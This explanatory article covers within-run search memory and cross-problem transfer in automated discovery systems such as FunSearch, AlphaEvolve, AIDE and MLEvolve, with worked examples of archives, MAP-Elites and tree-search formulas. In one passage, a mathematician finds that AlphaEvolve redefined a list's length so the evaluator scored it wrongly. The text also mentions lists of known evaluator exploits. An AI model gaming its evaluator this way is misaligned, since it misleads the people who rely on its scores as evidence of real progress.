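# Within-problem search memory and cross-problem research judgment in automated discovery systems

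## Discovery systems, search memory and research judgment

In an automated discovery system, a language model proposes solutions or experiments, a computer runs and scores them, and the results shape the next proposals. The best known are probably FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that look for mathematical constructions and algorithms by rewriting programs. Others run machine learning experiments. Such a system's best result is usually better after a hundred attempts than after one, because it records what it has tried and builds on that record. This improvement could be described as learning to do research. A student who improved in the same way over a first project would carry some of the benefit into the second. Whether the software carries any benefit to a new problem depends on what it stored, how long the stored material lasts, and how much of the thinking people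 had done before the search began.

### How a run works

The language model that writes new candidates is the proposer. A candidate is normally a program, and a second program, the evaluator, runs and scores it. People write the evaluator in advance. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, using deterministic evaluators whose score might be the number of edges in a graph or the density of a packing. The candidate and its score then go into the archive, or program database, which holds the attempts made so far.

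The harness is the set of rules that determine which past attempts the proposer sees, which of them it builds on, and how the system uses its budget. In a single step, according to a prompt printed in *EvoX* (2026), the harness picks a parent program and a type of modification, and may add a few other past programs as inspiration.

According to *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), all existing systems that evolve programs with a language model share one loop. The harness draws one or more parents from the archive, usually at random with a bias toward high scores. The proposer edits a single parent or combines several. The evaluator scores the result, which is added to the archive, and the loop repeats until it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of candidates. A run is one continuous attempt on one problem, from start to end of the budget.

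The proposer is usually the same model throughout a search, because its weights, the numbers that training changes, are fixed in ordinary use. Only the text in its prompt changes between attempts.

### An invented case: 26 circles, then 40 jobs

Suppose a team asks a discovery system to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) includes 26-circle packing among its test problems. The team allows 100 attempts, the same budget as each run in *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026).

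Attempt 1 is a five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1, with a 26th circle in a gap between four others. The grid contributes 2.5 and the extra circle adds its radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), about 0.041, so the score is 2.541. Attempt 14 crashes. At attempt 31 the proposer drops the grid and writes an optimiser that adjusts all the centres and radii together. By attempt 70 the program tries many random starting layouts and refines the most promising, and at attempt 100 the best score is 2.63.

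The team now asks the same system to schedule 40 jobs of different lengths on five identical machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. This problem has a new evaluator, and lower scores are better.

The coordinates of the circles are useless for scheduling. The habit of trying many random starts and refining the best could well help. So could a rule about placing the largest pieces first, if the system had learned one, since assigning the longest jobs first is a decent way to build a schedule. But the change that most improved the circle packing was to adjust everything slightly in whatever direction raised the score. This doesn't work for scheduling because each job runs on one machine or another, so its assignment can't be adjusted slightly. A system that relied too heavily on this method might produce a worse schedule than one with no experience of circle packing.

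Transfer is the change in performance on a new problem caused by experience on earlier ones. It may be negative, as the example suggests. The direct way to measure it is to compare two copies of one agent, a stateful copy that keeps its experience between problems and a reset copy that starts each problem afresh. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran such pairs through ordered series of machine learning tasks, giving both copies the same model, data and time budget. In the invented example, the stateful copy would start the schedule with its experience from the circles, which the reset copy would lack.

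### Four places where experience can be kept

Within-run memory is anything a system stores during a run and uses later in that run. Cross-problem memory is anything learned on earlier problems that is available when a new one begins. These memories can be stored in four places, which differ mainly in what it takes to erase the memory.

**The archive of one run** in the circles example is 100 programs with their scores and error reports. In the usual design, no later run reads this archive, though the files may survive on disk. Abaskohi and colleagues object that the next run therefore starts from nothing and rediscovers the same improvements and dead ends. Giving later runs the raw archive might not help much. Volkov and colleagues point out that a concrete program is usually tied to its own task, metric and interface, and that pooling many old experiments can put irrelevant material in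 front of the proposer.

Agents that work in long sessions also accumulate a conversation history and scratch files, which makes their experience harder to erase. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove an agent's experience near the midpoint of a task while keeping its current solution. They had to restart the agent, clear the notes it had saved to disk, and strip every comment out of the code, because some models had recorded findings there. Much of what the search produced survives this kind of wipe, because the code is itself a kind of record, for example when it already contains an optimiser and random restarts.

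Some systems keep written notes after a run ends. In SEDIMA, a language model turns each scored attempt into a short lesson about the type of change and its effect on the score. Before a later attempt, possibly on another problem, the system looks up lessons from similar situations and adds recommendations based on them to the proposer's prompt. EvoMem writes its notes after the run and links each idea to the programs it came from. Li and colleagues used a simpler method, a single file in which the model lists what worked, what failed and what might apply elsewhere. The stateful agents of Qin and colleagues resume the old session, with its transcript, files and code, instead of using separate notes.

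Notes remain after a run ends and when the agent moves to a new problem. They disappear when someone deletes them or starts the agent in a clean workspace, and a memory system may lose some detail when it merges two similar entries. SEDIMA has no mechanism for forgetting, so its store grows without limit, which Abaskohi and colleagues list as a weakness.

An ordinary run doesn't change the model's weights, so there is nothing in them to erase when the run ends. A "reset" agent loses only what it kept from its own earlier tasks. What it learned in training remains until further training changes it or the team swaps in a different model. This prior learning affects the first problem as well as the second. For example, a proposer whose training data included papers on circle packing has a head start on such problems from its first attempt. Qin and colleagues guarded against one form of this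 head start by giving public datasets neutral names, so that agents would not recognise them and take shortcuts. A team can also train the proposer on the results of its runs, in which case the weights do store experience from search.

The harness, including what its designers know, is the easiest store of cross-problem memory to overlook, because much of it looks like plain software or sits in people's heads. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. Before that, experts inside Google DeepMind had learned how to pose problems to it. For example, the kissing number problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. Asking AlphaEvolve directly for an arrangement of points worked less well than asking for a time-limited search that updated the points and the search function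 together. The team wrote such know-how into the instructions of the assistant that helps users set up experiments, along with a list of known ways candidates can exploit the evaluator. Newcomers therefore benefit from other people's earlier problems when they pose their first one, through memory held outside the archive.

Georgiev and colleagues report the same effect in their own work. They got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and they found that it always performed much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to build the smallest possible Nikodym set, a set of points with a certain property, in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it, in a one-line hint that contained no method, that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when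 q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out that order of points, and it eventually matched the known construction to leading order. This is a single example, but it suggests that the software was not responsible for all of the system's progress across 67 problems.

Resetting an agent does not change the harness. Its written rules stay in place until someone edits them, but the unwritten part is lost when the people who know it leave the project.

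### The parts of research judgment

Research judgment is skill at choosing problems and experiments before anyone knows their outcomes, and at drawing the right conclusions afterwards. Researchers more often call it research taste, and they divide it differently. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) include picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and their benchmark, *TasteVal*, covers the experimental part. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (choosing problems and noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look) from tactical taste (designing experiments and analysing their results). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

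Five components cover most of research judgment. The table shows what each would look like in the circle run, and whether the system has any opportunity to use it once people have supplied the problem and the evaluator.

| Component | In the circle-packing run | Open to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that circle packing deserves 100 attempts | No |
| Choosing an experiment | Replacing the grid with an optimiser at attempt 31 | Yes, though the harness often picks the starting program |
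| Predicting its outcome | Expecting the optimiser to beat the grid before running it | Yes, but the basic loop neither asks for a prediction nor checks one |
| Interpreting the outcome | Working out whether the gain came from moving the centres or from a longer computation | Partly: the evaluator fixes what counts as better |
| Knowing when to stop | Giving up on grids; ending the run when gains dry up | Partly: the system can drop an approach, but a preset limit usually ends the run |

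Experimental judgment is the part of research judgment used to design and interpret experiments on a problem already given, so it excludes the first row of the table. Prediction supports it because, as Jaffe and Sherburn argue, a researcher who can foresee a result need not use computing time to obtain it. There is less need to predict results when each attempt takes little computing time. A bad guess about circles uses up one of a hundred attempts, and the search can continue from other solutions in the archive.

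Interpretation is partly open because a score can go up for bad reasons. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length, so the evaluator scored it incorrectly. Users had to judge whether progress was real, using pictures and the constructions themselves as well as the score. They also used the shape of the score curve to decide whether to give a run more time.

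Stopping can also mean abandoning a problem for a different one, which no run of this kind tests. The AI researcher Jason Wei recalls in *Practicing AI research* that he saw little traction in his work on medical images and gave it up for language processing. The invented system would do the equivalent if it reported after 40 attempts that the circles are not worth the remaining 60 and proposed something else. The basic loop gives it no way to do that.

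Agents can still make substantial progress through experimental judgment when they don't choose the problem. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

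### The claim and how to check it

The claim to be judged is that a system which improves during a run is learning to do research. Nobody need dispute the weak version, that the team has a better circle packing at attempt 100 than at attempt 1. The strong version says that the rise from 2.541 to 2.63 is a reason to expect better choices on the schedule than a reset copy would make. It needs evidence from outside the run, and the checks are best made in this order, because a failure early on can settle the later ones:

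1. Find out what the system stores while it packs circles: programs and scores only, or also reasons and failed ideas.
2. Find out where the gain came from. The archive is one candidate, but 100 independent tries by a good proposer might have reached 2.63 as well, and so might a well-chosen set-up.
3. Trace what reaches the scheduling problem, and by which route: notes, changed weights or a changed harness. If nothing does, there is no experience to transfer.
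4. Compare stateful and reset copies on the schedule, with equal budgets, and allow for the possibility that the stateful copy does worse.
5. Measure judgment separately from search, by looking at the quality of choices and predictions made before the evaluator returns a score.
6. Decide what the circle result supports about the schedule, and then about problems that arrive without an evaluator.

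## What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store during a run

The method began with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced on 14 December 2023. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and is now a commercial cloud service. Both systems build up a large archive while they work on a problem, and they could carry to the next problem only what that archive records.

### One cycle of FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applies FunSearch mainly to the cap set problem. The problem concerns strings of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these strings in which no three sum to a multiple of 3 in every position. Geometrically, the strings are points, and no three points in a cap set lie on a line. With n = 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. With n = 8 there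 are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

People first write a skeleton, a program with one part left open. The cap set skeleton goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line with two points already in the set. The proposer writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The starting version, which gives every point a priority of 0, is already decent. If the points come in dictionary order, the skeleton keeps exactly those that use only the same two of the three digits, which gives 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions.

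FunSearch then repeats the following cycle:

1. The harness picks one of ten islands at random. An island is a separate population of programs, and all ten start with a copy of the same initial program.
2. On that island it picks clusters of programs, with a strong preference for high scores. A cluster contains the programs that have identical scores on every test. For example, programs that build cap sets of 9, 20 and 45 points in three, four and five dimensions share a cluster, however different their code is.
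3. It takes one program from each cluster it picked, favouring shorter ones, and stops at two.
4. It puts the two priority functions into the prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one last, and adds the empty heading of a version 2. The proposer fills in version 2, four times per prompt.
5. The evaluator runs the new programs, with a limit of 30 seconds for cap sets. It discards any that crash, run out of time or produce an invalid set. The others join the island their parents came from.

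The preference for high scores in step 2 follows a formula. If cluster i has score sᵢ, its chance of selection is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

The temperature T starts at 0.1, falls toward zero as the island accumulates 30,000 programs, and then resets to 0.1. At T = 0.1, a cluster that scores 0.1 points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that scores a full point higher is about 22,000 times as likely. An island therefore tends to settle on its highest-scoring clusters, so most of the variety has to come from keeping ten islands separate.

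Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the five of its ten islands whose best scores are lowest. It restarts each of these islands with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare an island to an experiment. Some experiments get stuck, and the reset replaces them with new ones that start from a better program. But each reset also erases any evidence of why the old ones got stuck, and a two-day run goes through about a dozen resets.

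The best cap set that FunSearch found in eight dimensions has 512 points, and only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Other problems were easier. In online bin packing, a program places items of different sizes, one at a time, into as few bins as possible. All ten runs on one family of test lists beat the two standard methods.

### What the FunSearch archive leaves out

The supplement to the FunSearch paper includes pseudocode for the whole system, which shows that the archive stores each program's code, its score on every test and its island. The archive doesn't record a program's parents, so nobody could use it to work out which change led to which gain. It also contains no failed programs or explanations.

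Each launch creates a new archive that initially contains only the program the user supplied, so each of the 140 cap set runs started from scratch. If the 30th run had been the first to find a cap set of 512 points, the 31st would still have begun with the supplied program, which gives every point a priority of 0.

FunSearch generated programs with Codey, a Google code model that the team used without further training. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that Codey uses little context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs and occasional interesting ideas rather than as a learner.

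### How one FunSearch result shaped later runs

Information passed from one FunSearch run to another through the researchers. Mathematicians can build large cap sets by combining small ones, and an admissible set specifies how to combine them. Better admissible sets raise the lower bound on the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. FunSearch found a complete admissible set with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

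The researchers wanted to understand the function that had produced the set, so they ran FunSearch again from that function, with a small penalty for giving high priority to vectors that the skeleton would have to reject. The new function was longer but easier to read. It used a coordinate's position only through its remainder on division by 4, which split the 12 coordinates into four groups of three. The researchers then checked the set itself and found that it stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group.

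The researchers guessed that symmetric sets might exist in other sizes, and rewrote the skeleton to build only those, which made the search space much smaller. New runs found a complete set with 15 coordinates and a partial one with 24, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Without the symmetry, FunSearch had not found the 15-coordinate set.

Experience with one problem helped with a harder, related one, but people had to notice the pattern, test it and guess that it would hold elsewhere. The later runs received a better skeleton but had no access to the archive where the pattern first appeared.

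### How AlphaEvolve differs

FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can change whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples from the proposer, while FunSearch needed millions. Its evaluator can spend hours on one candidate, while FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

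The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change with special comments, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. The prompt contains the program to improve, several earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or a relevant paper. The proposer outputs a diff, which is a list of edits that each specify the lines to find and their replacements. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a single diff to an image classifier replaces three blocks of the network with six and switches to a different training algorithm. The output also includes a few sentences explaining the reasons for the changes, which a system could store.

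Evaluation can happen in stages, with a candidate moving from small or easy tests to harder ones only if its early results are promising enough. This saves a lot of computing time but leaves the system with less information about weak candidates than about strong ones. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own prompts. In the design that Novikov and colleagues describe, the proposer suggests instructions and context for future prompts, and these go into a separate database, where they evolve alongside the programs for the task at hand. Of everything AlphaEvolve stores, this comes closest to advice on how to search. Some of it might be useful elsewhere, since an instruction such as "try many random starts" would suit many problems. The test they report compares matrix multiplication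 runs with and without prompt evolution, so it doesn't measure whether prompts evolved for one problem help with another.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve also stores the best construction found so far, such as the coordinates of a packing. Each candidate in these runs is a search program that receives this construction and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that make big gains from a random start tend to score best early in a run, and programs that are good at fine-tuning tend to score best later. Georgiev and colleagues call this method "search mode" and used it whenever they wanted a good construction and did not mind how the program found it.

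In search mode, the final construction often comes from a chain of different programs, and the top-ranked program at the end may only be good at improving packings that are already nearly perfect. This complicates reusing the results, because a program that the run abandoned in its first hour might well be a better starting point for a new problem.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of a set of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. For example, in a circle-packing problem of the kind used in the invented case, the best sum of radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

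AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of the code used to train Gemini, the family of models that serve as its proposers, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A run on one problem can therefore make the proposer for later problems available slightly sooner, but that proposer has not learned anything from the search. Novikov and colleagues mention training future models on AlphaEvolve's results as a natural next step, which they had not yet taken.

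### A small MAP-Elites grid

Novikov and colleagues say that a combination of islands and MAP-Elites inspired AlphaEvolve's archive. MAP-Elites is an older search algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by features other than their score and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. The paper's description of the archive doesn't give the features or size of any grid, so the following example is invented.

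Suppose the circle-packing system sorts its programs by length and by how many different radii their packings use. After some time the archive looks like this, with the best score in each cell:

| | 1–2 radii | 3–10 radii | More than 10 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 2.541 | 2.56 | empty |
| 50 lines or more | empty | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Three new programs arrive. The first has 80 lines, uses six radii and scores 2.60, so it replaces the program in its cell, which scored 2.59. The second has 40 lines, uses 14 radii and scores only 2.55, but the system keeps it because its cell is empty. The third has 120 lines, uses 20 radii and scores 2.61. The system discards it because its cell already holds a program that scores 2.62, even though 2.61 is higher than any score outside that cell.

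The archive now contains five programs, three of them short. A list of the five best scores would have kept the programs scoring 2.62, 2.61, 2.60, 2.59 and 2.56, four of which are long, and dropped the plain grid of equal circles, which scores 2.541. MAP-Elites keeps such programs because a mediocre candidate of an unusual kind may lead to solutions that the current leaders can't. An island model runs several such populations side by side and occasionally exchanges programs between them.

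A grid like this preserves variety within one problem, but its features may be meaningless in another. For example, the number of different radii is no use for sorting job schedules. Program length would still make sense, but someone would have to decide that it applies.

### What remains when a run ends

The table shows what happens to each kind of stored material, for FunSearch and for AlphaEvolve as Google now sells it.

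| Stored material | After the run | Does a run on a new problem read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs and their scores | Stay in that run's archive, except those FunSearch deleted in a reset | No, unless a person copies one across |
| Failed programs | FunSearch discards them; the cloud service logs them | No |
| Best construction | The user keeps it as the result | No |
| Evolved prompts (AlphaEvolve) | Sit in their own database | Not in the published design |
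| Weights of the proposer | Same as before the run | Yes, but they contain nothing from the run |
| Skeleton and evaluator | The user keeps the files | Only if the user adapts them |
| Written advice on setting up runs | Stays until people edit it | Yes, through a setup assistant |

AlphaEvolve's cloud service keeps a much fuller record than FunSearch did. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, it logs the code, scores and parents of every program the proposer generates, with a summary of the change. The user's evaluator can attach comments, for instance that a program has become 3% slower on a large dataset, and later prompts can use them. A team could search these records for kinds of change that usually help, which is roughly what SEDIMA does when it turns attempts into lessons.

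The cloud service files each program under a single experiment, its term for a run. A paused experiment can resume where it stopped, but a completed one cannot. To create an experiment, the user provides a title, a problem description of up to 5,000 characters and a programming language, plus settings for the budget, the models and how parent programs are chosen. None of these settings refers to an earlier experiment. A user could paste in an old program or a page of lessons as reference material, or use an old program as the new starting code. As documented, the service does neither automatically.

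If the user doesn't choose a proposer, the service assigns a default model, which Google updates as new models come out. The proposer can therefore change between experiments without the user doing anything. The default was Gemini 3.8 Flash for most of October 2026 and has been Gemini 4 Argon since 26 October. A team that relied on the default to pack circles in early October and schedule jobs in November would have used a different model for each problem. If the scheduling went surprisingly well, the result could easily be mistaken for evidence of learning from the circle packing.

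### Several problems in one run

Georgiev and colleagues got around the barrier between runs by putting related problems into the same run. In geometry, for example, they had each search program work on several numbers of points and several dimensions at once. A program that does well on one combination is often a good basis for others, and they report, as a lesson from practice, that results improved significantly. This suggests that search methods can carry over between closely related problems. However, people have to choose those problems in advance, and the archive doesn't help with problems that turn up after the run ends.

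The final program may still be useful after the run if it is general enough. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, a candidate program has to handle every size of a problem, and the evaluator scores it on many sizes. They tried this on Kakeya sets in a cube of p × p × p points, where p is prime and the arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points that works for every prime p leaving a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, the bound is 53 of the 125 points. The construction improves only slightly on earlier work, but it covers infinitely many sizes that the evaluator never tried.

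Many of the methods that had worked in three dimensions failed completely in four. AlphaEvolve found a good four-dimensional construction, but with more difficulty. To a mathematician, the step from three dimensions to four is small compared with the step from packing circles to scheduling jobs.

FunSearch's bin-packing programs generalised across sizes too. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one on lists of 120 items and tested it on longer lists. With 120 items, it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit, a standard method. With 1,000 items, the excess was 2.47% against 4.94%, so the program's advantage grew. This generalisation is useful, but it applies only to one finished program for one kind of problem, and FunSearch itself was no better at starting on a different one.

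Showing AlphaEvolve more of its past solutions can apparently make its programs generalise less well, even within a single problem. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that worked for all sizes, they sometimes got better results by showing AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions for small sizes only. They think that restricting the data encouraged more fundamental ideas.

### What people carry between problems

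Each new experiment on the cloud service needs a good deal of preparation. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* has the user write the starting code, the evaluator and the problem statement, and choose the budget and the models. It recommends pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties if the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates. At the end, the user takes the best program from the history and installs it. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that the evaluator is entirely up to the customer because it depends so much on the particular use. For the 67 problems of Georgiev and colleagues, preparation took up to a few hours per problem on average.

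Google's introductory tutorial happens to follow the same sequence as the invented case. Learners pack circles first, then repeat the steps on a travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The stated reason for the repetition is "so the pattern sticks", but only the learner remembers the pattern, because the second experiment starts with its own archive.

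Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* lists six "skills", files of instructions for a coding assistant, which come with the cloud service and give written advice much like the setup assistant's. They cover designing an experiment, running it, monitoring it and using the result. The coding assistant can use one of them to advise on whether a problem suits AlphaEvolve, based on the official reference guide. People at Google maintain this part of the harness.

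Google Cloud now tells all AlphaEvolve users that scores should ideally be continuous, a rule that applies to many problems and that people learned by watching runs fail. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a mathematician who was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (flat slices through a space) that together cut every edge of a structure. The search got stuck because the score was a whole number and didn't show progress between one number and the next. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions, with a high penalty for each missed edge. Georgiev and colleagues had met the same difficulty in a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, where counting the touching cylinders worked less well than a score based on the distances between them. The archives of those runs contained the same failures, but the rule did not come from the archives.

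Expert hints are more specific to one problem. Besides the one-line hint about Nikodym sets, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction of such sets. It reproduced the construction after a few hundred iterations and improved on it slightly for small primes. In their experience, AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of the advice while keeping to its gist, so the expert often chooses the direction of the search. An assessment that InfoQ (2026) carried when AlphaEvolve became generally available attributes almost all the results of such systems to very well designed environments for the model and the search algorithm. That probably understates the proposer's contribution, given how much of the code it writes, but it is a useful correction to accounts that leave out the setup.

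The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues created more than 2,300 experiments, or over 200 each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. A typical participant started with short runs, looked at what went wrong, changed the setup and tried again, and only later committed to runs of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish what the mathematicians learned about the problem from what they learned at the same time about how AlphaEvolve behaves. They learned about AlphaEvolve mostly by trial and error, and much of that knowledge was hard to put into words. Some also studied promising branches of a run to extract the underlying idea and apply it to other problems.

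Participants had to keep track of all this largely by themselves. They soon had dozens of slightly different experiments, and one said that telling them apart was "really difficult" and required opening each one to see what had changed. Another asked for a tree of the modifications and a better way to restore earlier versions.

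## What tree-search agents store during machine learning experiments

In machine learning engineering, a candidate is usually a script that prepares data, trains a model and makes predictions. One attempt can take hours, so agents in this field make far fewer attempts than FunSearch did, and many keep a fuller record of each. AIDE, which Weco AI released in April 2024, is a simple example. According to *MLE-World* (2026), most later agents of this kind build on it.

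### How AIDE builds its tree

In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested the agent of that name on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In one competition, entrants receive hourly bike rentals for the first 19 days of each month and predict the hourly totals for the remaining days. AIDE's entry ranked 262nd of 3,243, its best result in a set of 16 competitions.

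AIDE stores its attempts in a tree with an empty root. Every other node is a complete script with its score, and each branch connects a script to a new version of it. The proposer can add a node in three ways:

- **Draft:** it outlines a short plan for a model and writes a script from scratch.
- **Debug:** it reads the error log of a broken script and repairs the code without changing the approach.
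- **Improve:** it makes exactly one change to a working script, such as a different training algorithm, so that the new score shows the effect of that change.

For the bike rentals, the first drafts might be a set of decision trees, a linear model and a neural network that crashes. Fixing the crash would add a node below the neural network, and adding a feature for rush hours might add one below the decision trees.

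AIDE chooses each step by a fixed rule in the harness. It drafts scripts until it has enough initial ones, then debugs any broken script that has repair attempts left. If there are none to debug, it greedily improves the working script with the best score.

*MLE-World* explains that each AIDE script holds back part of the training data and computes its own validation score on it. A language model then reads the output to extract the score and check for failure, so AIDE doesn't need a separate evaluator like the ones AlphaEvolve's users write. The competition's hidden test set determines the final result.

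A node in an AIDE tree stores more about a program than FunSearch's archive does. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) lists the node's contents as the plan, the code, the output and an analysis that a language model writes after each execution. The tree also keeps failed scripts and records which script each new version came from. Someone could therefore use the tree to work out which changes helped, at least on the competition it was built for.

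### Choosing which node to expand

A greedy policy can spend a day refining an approach that will never be very good. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied alternatives by separating the harness's search policy, which picks a node, from its operators, which are the instructions for drafting, repairing, improving or combining scripts. Their software, AIRA-dojo, can run the same operators under different policies.

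One of these policies is Monte Carlo tree search. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCT value (upper confidence bound for trees) until it reaches a script with no children. The proposer then writes five new versions of that script. The UCT value is

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

Here v is a child node and u is its parent. N(v) is the number of scripts the agent has evaluated at v or below it, and N(u) is the same count for u. Q(v) is the mean score of the scripts counted in N(v), rescaled so that the run's worst score so far is 0 and its best is 1. The constant c sets how much the policy favours less-explored nodes, and Toledo and colleagues normally set it to 0.25. They add a tiny constant to N(v) to avoid division by zero.

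Suppose the bike run has three working drafts and the agent has evaluated 18 scripts in total. Then N(u) is 18, and its natural logarithm is 2.89.

| Draft | N(v) | Q(v) | Exploration bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, decision trees | 11 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| B, linear model | 6 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| C, neural network | 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.98 |

The policy picks C, although it has the lowest mean, because the agent has tried it only once. If the five new versions of C also average 0.55, N(C) rises to 6 and C's value falls to 0.73. A is then ahead again at 0.93, after the agent has used five executions on C.

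PUCT is a related rule that became well known through AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It adds P(v), a guess at how promising each child is before the search has tested it:

PUCT(v) = Q(v) + c_puct P(v) √N(u) / (1 + N(v)).

The constant c_puct plays the same role as c. If c_puct is 1 and each draft has a prior P(v) of 1/3, PUCT also picks C, which scores 1.26, compared with 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B. If a model instead assigns priors of 0.70 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.05 to C, the search stays with A, which scores 1.05, compared with 0.85 for B and 0.66 for C.

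Research judgment can enter these rules through the prior, which estimates the value of an approach before it is tried. In code search, the available priors have not been very good. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024) derived them from the probabilities that a language model assigned to its own text, and PUCT performed about as well as UCT. One possible explanation given in the paper is that these probabilities reflect how likely the next piece of text is, which is a poor guide to whether the whole program is good.

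A Google system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) scores node i as rᵢ + c_puct E(i). rᵢ depends on how the node's score ranks among the others, and E(i) depends on the node's visits relative to the tree's total. Using ranks makes it easier to use one value of c_puct for many tasks. The developers tuned c_puct on Kaggle competitions and found that 1 worked well. They carried that value over from earlier problems, so it is a small piece of cross-problem memory in the harness.

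The mean may also be the wrong statistic when only the best script counts. If four of a draft's five versions are poor and one is excellent, the draft's mean score is mediocre. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) instead uses the maximum, in a search adapted from TTT-Discover, a system that also trains its proposer.

The counts and averages record where the search has produced good results so far. They are tied to particular scripts, so they would be useless in a different competition, such as one about bird calls.

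### What the proposer sees of earlier attempts

A large tree doesn't fit into a prompt, so AIDE shows the proposer the script it has to change, a short description of the data and a summary of the tree. The summary lists each attempt's main idea, score and settings, along with any hints for debugging. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with agents that add every observation to one conversation, which eventually fills the model's context.

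AIRA-dojo's own operators give the proposer less information. When it improves a script, its prompt includes the code, the output and the ideas already tried on that script, with an instruction to propose something different, but not what happened on other branches. Toledo and colleagues wanted to keep the prompt short and stop the proposer from returning to the same few ideas. When the proposer debugs a script, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs so that it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same fix. The harness removes the model's private reasoning from its answers, so a reason is available to later steps only if the proposer also wrote it into the plan.

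### MLEvolve's retrospective memory

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a more selective memory. After each valid execution, the agent saves the plan, the outcome, an analysis and the feedback. When the proposer later writes a rough plan, the harness uses it as a search query to find similar successes and failures from anywhere in the run. The proposer then revises the plan using these records. After a crash, the harness uses the error message to search for similar errors that the agent has already resolved.

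The harness ranks the records twice, once by shared keywords and once by similarity of meaning, and combines the two ranks:

score(d) = α / (k + r_lex(d)) + (1 − α) / (k + r_vec(d)).

Here d is a record, r_lex is its rank by keywords and r_vec is its rank by meaning. α sets the balance between the two ranks, and k makes small differences in rank matter less. Because records are also ranked by meaning, one about "uneven classes" can turn up for a plan about "rare bird species" even though they share no words.

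MLEvolve also passes experience directly between scripts. When a branch stops improving, the proposer reviews the branch's recent history, and later in the run it may also see the best scripts from other branches. In a competition on retinal photographs, one branch stalled after six steps. Because several attempts to reduce overfitting had failed, the proposer concluded that the network's design was the limit and proposed adding a second type of network, better suited to tiny local features. This resembles the interpretation of results that research judgment requires, although a plausible diagnosis can be wrong.

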